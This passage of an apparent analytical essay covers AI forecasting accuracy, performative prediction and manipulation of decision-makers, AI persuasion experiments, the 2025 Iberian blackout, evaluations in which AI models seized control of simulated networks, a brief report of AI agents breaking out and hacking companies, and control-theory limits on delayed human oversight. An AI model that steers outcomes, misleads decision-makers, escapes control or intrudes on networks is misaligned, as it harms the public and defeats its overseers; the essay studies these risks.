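This is substantial evidence that the second forecaster understood the subject better. The evidence is weaker if someone picked the most embarrassing forecast from hundreds. We also can't infer much from it about how well the same people forecast elections.

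Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Todd (2026) gives several in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

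These misses are not independent, since faster progress than expected would explain them all. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Some people have predicted AI's abilities well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while the political ones mostly didn't.

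Favoring the status quo, which usually helps forecasters, may explain part of the problem. Metaculus tells its own bots to give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions about governments and companies, but it makes forecasts too low when a field is speeding up.

### What a forecast costs in time and money

AI systems forecast much faster than people, even if they are only about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A competing system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that the estimates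 are right, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

A team of human superforecasters would take weeks to answer a question like this and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the client waits three weeks, the AI system delivers its answer about 6,000 times faster. Much of that difference is the time spent finding the forecasters, agreeing on the exact question and waiting for them to be free.

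The difference in working time is smaller. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI system can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour, which is 80 times as fast for a 40-hour week. De Neufville is an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

Speed can also improve accuracy a little. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but a fast system can do one. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Spending more on each forecast may help too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the makers of the 15 best bots in one contest spent about $1.40 a question, compared with $0.50 for lower-ranked bots.

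### What thousands of forecasts an hour would add

At five minutes per forecast, a system could make 1,000 forecasts an hour by running about 83 at a time. At $8 each, they would cost $8,000. Their usefulness would depend on whether they answer one question or many.

Repeating the same question soon stops helping, because different forecasts share some of their errors. If each forecast has an error variance (its average squared error) of σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n forecasts has an error variance of:

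σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors of individual forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance to 55% of a single forecast's, but averaging 1,000 only cuts it to just over 50%. The remaining error comes from what the forecasts have in common, such as an assumption that AI will progress slowly.

FutureEval shows a similar pattern. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse, partly because they included weaker bots.

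AI forecasting is much more useful when it covers many different questions. Few organisations would pay a human team to estimate whether each of 1,000 suppliers will deliver late, but an AI system could do it in an hour. It could also revise every estimate soon after important news, while a human team might need days. Each forecast would be only as good as an expert's, but the organisation would have forecasts for decisions it now makes without any.

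One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. This is compatible with Dominus' finding, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks most wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors were arriving with similar systems. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

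Making more forecasts doesn't let anyone predict further ahead, so a thousand forecasts of a chaotic event can all be equally uninformed. Having many forecasts is more useful to someone choosing between plans, who could ask for the likely result of each one. That requires conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly don't test.

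## Whether a good forecaster can also steer events

Choosing between plans requires causal forecasts, which estimate what would change if someone made an event happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that another event happens, for whatever reason. A planner who confuses the two can pick the worse plan. Even a thermostat relies on cause and effect, since it works only if turning on the heating warms the room.

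### When a conditional forecast misleads

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damages. The estimate was 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced models by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

In the model's reasoning, the pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and Congress would pass it only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. A policymaker might instead conclude that the pause itself makes a disaster eight times as likely.

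Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a shock has a 5% chance, and Congress passes a pause after 30% of shocks and never without one. After a shock, the chance of a disaster is 60% with a pause and 70% without. If there is no shock, it is 5%. The chance of a shock without a pause is then 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and the conditional forecasts are:

With a pause: 60%

Without a pause: (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.035 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 + 0.035) = 7%

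In this example, a pause after the shock lowers the risk from 70% to 60%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the pause look eight times as dangerous as no pause. A causal forecast would show the reduction, because it would compare the risk with and without a pause once the shock has happened.

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. It considers the resulting forecasts causal if the decision belongs to one specific person who supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. A foundation choosing grants fits these conditions well. The company bases its confidence on reading the system's reasoning, not on a scored test. It didn't apply the method to the pause.

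Alexander describes a more systematic approach, which is to add other relevant facts to the condition, such as whether the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do it for about $8,200, at the $8 a forecast mentioned earlier. Cheap, fast forecasting could help with steering here, but only if the list includes the facts that matter, and nobody has studied how well this works in practice.

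### Testing causal forecasts in a game

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, who spoke to its researchers in November 2026, the systems seemed to misunderstand the concept. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They are preparing a new benchmark. Claude Opus 5's answer about the pause suggests that newer models understand conditional questions better, since it kept strictly to the question.

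Causal forecasts are harder to score because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilisation will have. The researchers let the game continue and score the answers. For a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing and play on.

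The two changes Lee and colleagues have tried so far are switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. Knowing about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models they compared, but only by 0.013 to 0.062 points on average. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 with the change of government. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts with the change of government were worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

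The models also forecast poorly far ahead when nothing had changed. Their average Brier score went from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, where always answering 50% would again have scored better. They also underestimated disasters. In a related analysis of the longest forecasts, the model gave each treasury a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half did. Ten people who tried 24 of the questions did no better than if they had spread their probabilities evenly.

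Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as a demonstration. The computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, so the game can't show how well a model would predict the effects of a plan on people who notice it and adapt.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also change events. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

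Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions. A model is at a stable point if no other settings would predict those outcomes better:

θ_stable = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θ_stable)

A forecasting model is at a stable point when retraining it on the results of its own use leaves it unchanged. For a single published probability, this means that the forecast equals the event's probability once the forecast is published. A different forecast may still have a smaller average error, because publishing it can make the outcome easier to predict.

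Suppose that savers read a well-known forecaster's estimate of the chance of a bank run, and that a higher estimate makes more of them withdraw their money. If the published forecast is p, then:

chance of a bank run = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Gap between them | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
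| 0 | 10% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast in the table has the highest score, which is the worst. A forecaster rewarded purely for accuracy does best by publishing 0 or 1, because either forecast makes the outcome more certain. The two score equally well, so the reward gives the forecaster no reason to prefer calm to a bank run.

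The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the chance of a run were 0.6 + 0.2p, the honest forecast would be 75%, but the best-scoring forecast would be 83%, which would bring about a 77% chance. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, under two simple kinds of influence, no strictly proper rule makes the honest answer to a yes-or-no question the best-scoring one, except when that answer is 50%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found in simple simulations that the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5% to 10%.

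Even a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to steer events, because steering them can make its forecasts come true. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there.

An AI system won't necessarily steer events to improve its forecasting score. If it learns only from past events, it can't improve its score by changing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the problem could still arise. For example, a system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition might also favour forecasters whose predictions came true because people believed them.

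### Remedies and their costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small random share of a system's forecasts from everyone and rewarding the system only for the accuracy of those. The system then has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Suppose a bank run has a 10% chance of happening if no forecast is published, but an 18% chance if people read a forecast of 10%. The system would still publish 10%.

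In an experiment, researchers trained a system to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Public forecasts affected those profits, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The system became almost perfectly accurate when nobody saw its forecasts, but its forecasts were still wrong when people saw them. The method also requires people to go without some of the answers they ask for. They can't get those answers from a second system, because the first might predict that they would and account for the second answer's influence.

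Another remedy is to change how forecasts are scored. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But under such rules, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. An AI system trained this way might therefore forecast poorly wherever the reward for accuracy is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

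*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests scoring a forecast by how far it is from the probability it brought about. In the bank-run table, this makes 0.5 the best forecast. But someone has to estimate that probability, and whether a single bank fails or survives is too little evidence, so the method needs repeated or closely similar events.

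Retraining can also lead to an honest forecast. The forecaster publishes a number, sees how often runs follow, publishes that frequency as the next forecast, and repeats. Starting from 90% in the bank-run example, the forecasts would be 82%, then 76%, then 70%, gradually approaching 50%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out conditions that guarantee this. In the example, those conditions require each extra percentage point in the forecast to change the chance of a run by less than one point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a suitably adjusted form of retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if some part of what it predicts doesn't depend on the model.

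An honest forecast can still decide what happens if there is more than one stable point. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank run with stable points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining that starts slightly below 60% moves towards 10%, while retraining that starts slightly above it moves towards 90%. The bank is much safer in one case than in the other, even though the forecaster is honest in both.

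Sometimes a forecaster can't honestly make any prediction, because publishing it would make it false. For example, predicting many Covid-19 cases might always lead to social distancing that prevents them, while predicting few might lead people to relax, so that cases rise. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast solves this problem. The forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, because people's response to the forecast doesn't make either prediction false.

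That creates a new opportunity for manipulation, because the forecaster can influence which option people choose. In one of Hudson's examples, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest forecaster would lead a decision-maker to choose the better option, and would expect a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that claimed the better option had only a 20% chance would lead the decision-maker to choose the worse one. Its expected score would improve to 0.19, because the outcome of an option with a 25% chance of success is easier to predict than that of one with a 50% chance.

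Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete and to reward each for how much more accurate it is than the others. For each option, the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast. If two forecasters both understate the better option, their scores are equal and neither gains an advantage. If one is honest instead, the decision-maker chooses the better option, and the honest forecaster gains an advantage by scoring 0.25 against the other's 0.34 (lower scores are more accurate).

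The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, relying on the most favourable forecast tends to favour options that a forecaster has overrated by mistake. The method gives only a weak incentive for accuracy about options that nobody chooses, unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random. Hudson tested it in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competition prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned to manipulate, but Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex settings with real data.

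### How far AI can change people's minds

A system can influence people more directly through conversation than by publishing forecasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again.

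Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

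In the same experiments, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only 0.6 points on average for models from leading developers. Those models may write more consistent replies, which would make choosing among them less useful.

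To personalise the predictions, the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. The models apparently learned more about what persuades people in general than about what would persuade a particular person. Detailed records also did little to improve predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. Choosing the best of 12 replies is much easier than predicting what someone will do next month.

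*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also raised over three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The donation result matters because people's behavior is harder to change than the opinions they report.

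### Whether speed makes AI more persuasive

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words. The AI started its replies in less than a second and wrote 294 words on average. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds a reply, and compared it with debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The AI's advantage over these debaters was 4.1 points without the limits and zero, give or take about 1.6 points, with them.

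Speed therefore matters within a conversation because it lets the AI present more information before the other person loses patience. The experiment limited speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. There is also less room for further gains from speed, because reading is already the slow part of the conversation. A 294-word reply takes about 74 seconds to read at the average rate.

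An AI system can gain much more by holding many conversations at once, if enough people are willing to talk. Participants in these experiments were paid, but most people who receive an unexpected political message have no such reason to stay. If 1% of a country's adults took part and moved by 13 points, average opinion would move by only 0.13 points. That could still matter in a very close contest, unless the other side had a similar system.

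Running more copies of an AI system doesn't make any one person change their mind faster. People still have to read, think and perhaps talk to friends, and much of the effect of persuasion is gone a month later. A system that can act through machines without first persuading anyone avoids these delays.

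## What could be reached through networks and connected devices

A network connection can let an AI system read data from a device, which helps it forecast, or send the device commands, which lets it act without persuading anyone first. A system that can read a device's data can't always control it. A smart meter, for example, may report a household's electricity use without accepting any command that would change it. Commands can also fail to produce the intended physical effect, as when a heater accepts a command to warm a room but is too weak to do it.

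The people responsible for a system don't always have the best access to it. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, grid operators could neither monitor nor control most small rooftop solar installations, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Investigators learned how those installations had behaved from two companies that make inverters, the devices that link solar panels to the grid. Those companies, which weren't responsible for keeping the grid running, had data that would have been useful in the control room.

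### How quickly physical things respond

However quickly a command arrives, the time until something physical changes depends on the thing itself. Suppose that a 3-kilowatt heater has to warm a 150-litre tank of water by 40 degrees. Each litre needs about 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the heater takes:

150 × 4.2 × 40 ÷ 3 = 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours

A water supply can take hours to fail after its pumps stop, and a faster controller wouldn't shorten that delay. If a town keeps 2 million litres in a water tower and uses 250,000 litres an hour, the taps will run for eight hours. That is long enough for someone to notice, drive to the pumping station and restart the pumps by hand, provided the level gauge works and somebody looks at it.

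A device that does its job slowly can still change demand on the power grid suddenly. The heater needs more than two hours to warm the water, but it draws its full 3 kilowatts almost as soon as it switches on. One heater makes no difference to a grid, but a very large number of them switching on together might.

| Physical change | Time |
|---|---|
| A protection relay on a power grid detects a fault | About 15 to 40 milliseconds |
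| A heater that has just switched on adds to the grid's demand | Well under a second |
| The grid of Spain and Portugal breaks away from its neighbours after the first large disconnection, on 28 April 2025 | 24 seconds |
| A 3-kilowatt heater warms 150 litres of water by 40 degrees | 2.3 hours |
| The town in the example runs out of water | 8 hours |
| The last regions of Spain get their power back after the blackout | Up to 16 hours |

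If an AI gains access to a slow system, overseers have time to respond, however fast the AI is. They have less time with a power grid because supply and demand have to stay in balance from moment to moment, and much of the equipment disconnects automatically when something is wrong.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout cut power to more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators investigated it and published its findings in March 2026. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's own inquiry ruled out a cyberattack. The board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also said nothing in the panel's findings pointed to one, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

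The cause was a self-reinforcing rise in voltage. Power lines that carry little electricity tend to push the voltage up. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing "reactive power", which flows back and forth without doing useful work. But when the voltage gets too high, a plant disconnects automatically to protect its equipment. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next plant disconnects.

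The briefing on ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the times of the main events, and Power Magazine adds the first and last:

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in the grid |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
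| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

An operator who started reading about the first disconnection as it happened could have read 75 words before the second one occurred. Five seconds later, the lines to France and Morocco were gone.

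Operators had equipment that might have helped. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low. They had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and the panel found that this took longer than the time they had.

The automatic defences were fast enough but were designed for a different problem. When power plants fail, the frequency of the alternating current usually drops, and the grid responds by cutting off some customers until supply and demand match again. This load shedding worked as designed on 28 April, but cutting off customers doesn't lower a voltage that is already too high. The panel concluded that the existing defences could not have stopped a cascade of this kind. Its simulations also showed that more rotating machinery, which makes a grid's frequency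 change more slowly, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

This is strong evidence that ordinary automation can outrun people. Like the market crashes, the collapse came from many devices that each followed a simple rule. It is weaker evidence that people couldn't have controlled the grid. Voltages had been varying unusually since mid-morning, and in the half hour before the collapse, operators responded to two bouts of oscillation with measures that calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Other causes were years old. Spanish rules let the voltage go as high as 435 kilovolts, against 420 elsewhere in Europe, while some plants were not required to stay connected above that limit. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, regardless of the voltage.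 Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

People could have changed any of these things months in advance, but they could not understand and correct the problem in the minute and a half after the voltage began to rise. The panel describes the remedies, including automatic switching of the shunt reactors, as already technically feasible.

### Whether hijacked appliances could destabilise a grid

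*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) examines what might happen if someone gained control of a large number of internet-connected heaters and air conditioners. The attacker would not need access to a power plant or control room, because the appliances themselves would change the demand for electricity. *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated* (Loeb, 2018) reports that the Princeton researchers' simulations ended in a blackout.

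Huang and colleagues replied in 2019 that the protections grids already have would contain most of the effect. A sudden jump in demand affects a grid much like the loss of a power plant, since both leave too little electricity to meet demand. Load shedding, which is designed for such shortages, would cut power to some customers for a while but keep the grid as a whole running. A simulation that leaves out such protections will therefore overstate the damage to a real grid.

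Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. European rules, as quoted in *2025-April-28*, a university blog about the Iberian blackout, require the continental grid to keep reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW. Loeb writes that a connected heater or air conditioner may use between 1,500 and 5,000 watts. The number of appliances that would have to switch on together to use up those reserves is then:

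3,000,000,000 watts ÷ 5,000 watts = 600,000 large appliances

3,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,500 watts = 2,000,000 small ones

All the devices would have to be off beforehand and respond at nearly the same moment. Households in the same region tend to heat or cool at the same times, so many devices would already be running. If the reserves were used up, load shedding would come next, so a blackout would not necessarily follow.

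The events in Spain make this picture less reassuring. By 12:33:18, the grid had lost a little over 2,500 MW of generation, less than the 3,000 MW that the reserves are meant to cover. It collapsed anyway because the problem was voltage, and the protections were built mainly for frequency. Small devices also contributed. In the last minute before the first large disconnection, the net demand of local grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched themselves off. So the reply by Huang and colleagues is convincing for disturbances that engineers prepared for, but less so for ones they hadn't thought of. The collapse doesn't show that anyone could deliberately cause such a disturbance with appliances. It needed an unusual combination of conditions, and the same losses on another day might have done little harm.

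A simple program can switch a million devices at once by sending them all the same command, so an AI system's speed of thought would add almost nothing to this step. Getting control of the devices is the hard part. It takes knowledge and persistence, and capable AI might make more of a difference there.

### What AI systems can do on a network

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network at a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI tests, it contained no deliberate weakness for the AI models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further help.

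AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
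|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra and was nearly three times as fast. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer. The models also did original research, forming and testing hypotheses, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

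Several conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to an alarm. One built-in Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

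The simulated network also differed from real ones in ways that could make an intruder's task easier or harder. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. It also had no old, forgotten equipment and no employees who might make mistakes, both of which tend to help an intruder. AISI notes that more money, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

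An earlier and less alarming evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened ones, meaning those with strong defences throughout. AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, since its network had a missing security feature and an accidental opening. Still, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. That category covers models that can, among other things, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

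AISI has a separate test for whether AI systems can take control of machinery rather than just office computers. The test, called Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. So AI systems can sometimes get as far as the computers that send commands to physical equipment, at least in a simulation. A real plant would also have mechanical safety devices and staff who can work the valves by hand.

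Real-world attacks have so far been less inventive. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC describes many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but says that none of them used a new kind of weakness. AI mainly lets attackers work faster, more cheaply and on more targets at once. The OpenAI agents that broke out in 2026 hacked companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without a human attacker. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief*.

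### Hours to break in, minutes to respond

An intrusion that takes 15 hours is slow enough for people to respond to, since it lasts about 2,300 times as long as the 24 seconds that the operators in Spain had. AI's main advantage here is throughput. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts, each on a different network, would cost about $17,000, and the copies could all work at the same time. No criminal group could hire 100 skilled people for 15 hours at that price.

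Defenders do not always use the time available to them. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which specialists from America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried to break into two organisations at once, a provider of government services and the operator of a water system. At one, staff spotted the first intrusion and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, staff missed the real alarms among the false ones, and nobody responded. The intruders there eventually read the security team's e-mail to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

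The faster team reacted within a small fraction of the time that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its quickest success. AISI's test had no such team, so it doesn't show whether the model would have recovered from losing its foothold every few minutes. But CISA's specialists eventually took over the main network of both organisations in the exercise, which is a reason for caution. Staff disconnected three machines within 20 minutes, which was quick enough to stop each intrusion they saw, but they missed others.

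## What a slow overseer can control in a fast system

Whether a 20-minute response is fast enough depends on how fast the problem grows. A problem that doubles every ten minutes is four times as large by the time staff act, while one that doubles every minute is about a million times as large. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback control, shows how much delay an overseer can tolerate.

### Why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom

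*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses a stick balanced on someone's palm to explain the effect of delay. If the stick leans a little, gravity makes it lean more, so the tilt grows exponentially until the person moves their hand back under the stick. That correction comes about 0.3 seconds late, mainly because vision is slow.

Short sticks fall faster than long ones. For a light stick, the tilt grows at a rate of about √(g ÷ l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is two-thirds of the stick's length. The tilt of a 1.5-metre stick doubles every 0.22 seconds, and the tilt of a 15-centimetre pencil doubles every 0.07 seconds.

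The person also misjudges the stick's position slightly, and these errors grow during the delay. Suppose that the person follows a linear rule, so that a tilt twice as large leads to a correction twice as large. Leong and Doyle prove that under any such rule, the worst-case amplification of the errors is at least:

e^(growth rate × delay)

If the errors fluctuate at the most harmful rhythm, the long stick swings at least about 2.6 times as far as the errors, and the pencil at least about 20 times as far. This is why most people can balance a broom but not a pencil. Practice helps only to the extent that it shortens the delay in reacting.

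Where the person looks also matters. If they see only a point a third of the way up the long stick, the minimum rises from 2.6 to about 15, so a badly chosen measurement does almost as much harm as replacing the stick with a pencil. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem in 2012, because the account they were watching mixed the faulty router's positions with others.

### A process that doubles every ten minutes

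The same mathematics applies to slower processes. Suppose that a chemical tank has to stay at 80°C. If it gets slightly too warm, the reaction speeds up and heats it further. If it gets too cool, the reaction slows down and the tank cools further. Left alone, the gap from 80°C doubles every ten minutes, which gives a growth rate of:

ρ = ln 2 ÷ 10 = 0.0693 per minute

The simplest way to control the tank is to adjust the cooling in proportion to the gap. This works without a delay, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the growth. But Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay*, show that it fails once the delay reaches 1/ρ, however strong the correction:

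1 ÷ 0.0693 = 14.4 minutes

Stronger corrections fail at even shorter delays. If the operator corrects twice as strongly as the minimum that would work with no delay, the tank becomes unstable at a delay of 8.7 minutes. At five times that minimum, it becomes unstable at 4 minutes. The operator keeps cooling the tank after it has already cooled down, then warms it for too long, and the temperature swings grow.

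An operator who knows how the tank behaves, and remembers which corrections have yet to take effect, can allow for the delay by working out what the temperature will be when the next correction takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues use such predictions to stabilise processes with a known delay. So the 14-minute limit applies to simple correction, but not to every operator.

Prediction doesn't remove the limit that Leong and Doyle prove, however. With a delay of 30 minutes, an error has time to double three times before the correction arrives:

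e^(0.0693 × 30) = 2³ = 8

| Delay | Simple correction | Lowest possible worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Works over a wide range of strengths | 1.1 |
| 10 minutes | Works only if it is gentle | 2 |
| 14.4 minutes | Fails at any strength | 2.7 |
| 30 minutes | Fails | 8 |
| 1 hour | Fails | 64 |
| 2 hours | Fails | 4,096 |

If the thermometer's errors are 0.1°C, an operator who is 30 minutes late can't rule out swings of 0.8°C, which may be acceptable. At two hours, the formula gives swings of more than 400°C, so the operator has no useful control. Control can go from good to useless when the delay grows by only a few doubling times.

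People often make up for a delay by predicting. In *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov, 2018), students balanced a virtual stick with a computer mouse. When they couldn't tell which way the stick would fall, they usually responded 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after it appeared. In another test, they could see the stick throughout, but the mouse had no effect until the stick had tilted by ten degrees. Eight of the ten students, on average across their attempts, started moving the mouse before then. Prediction works for a stick that always falls in the same way, but an AI agent that makes its own plans gives an overseer much less basis for prediction.

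### How much information control takes

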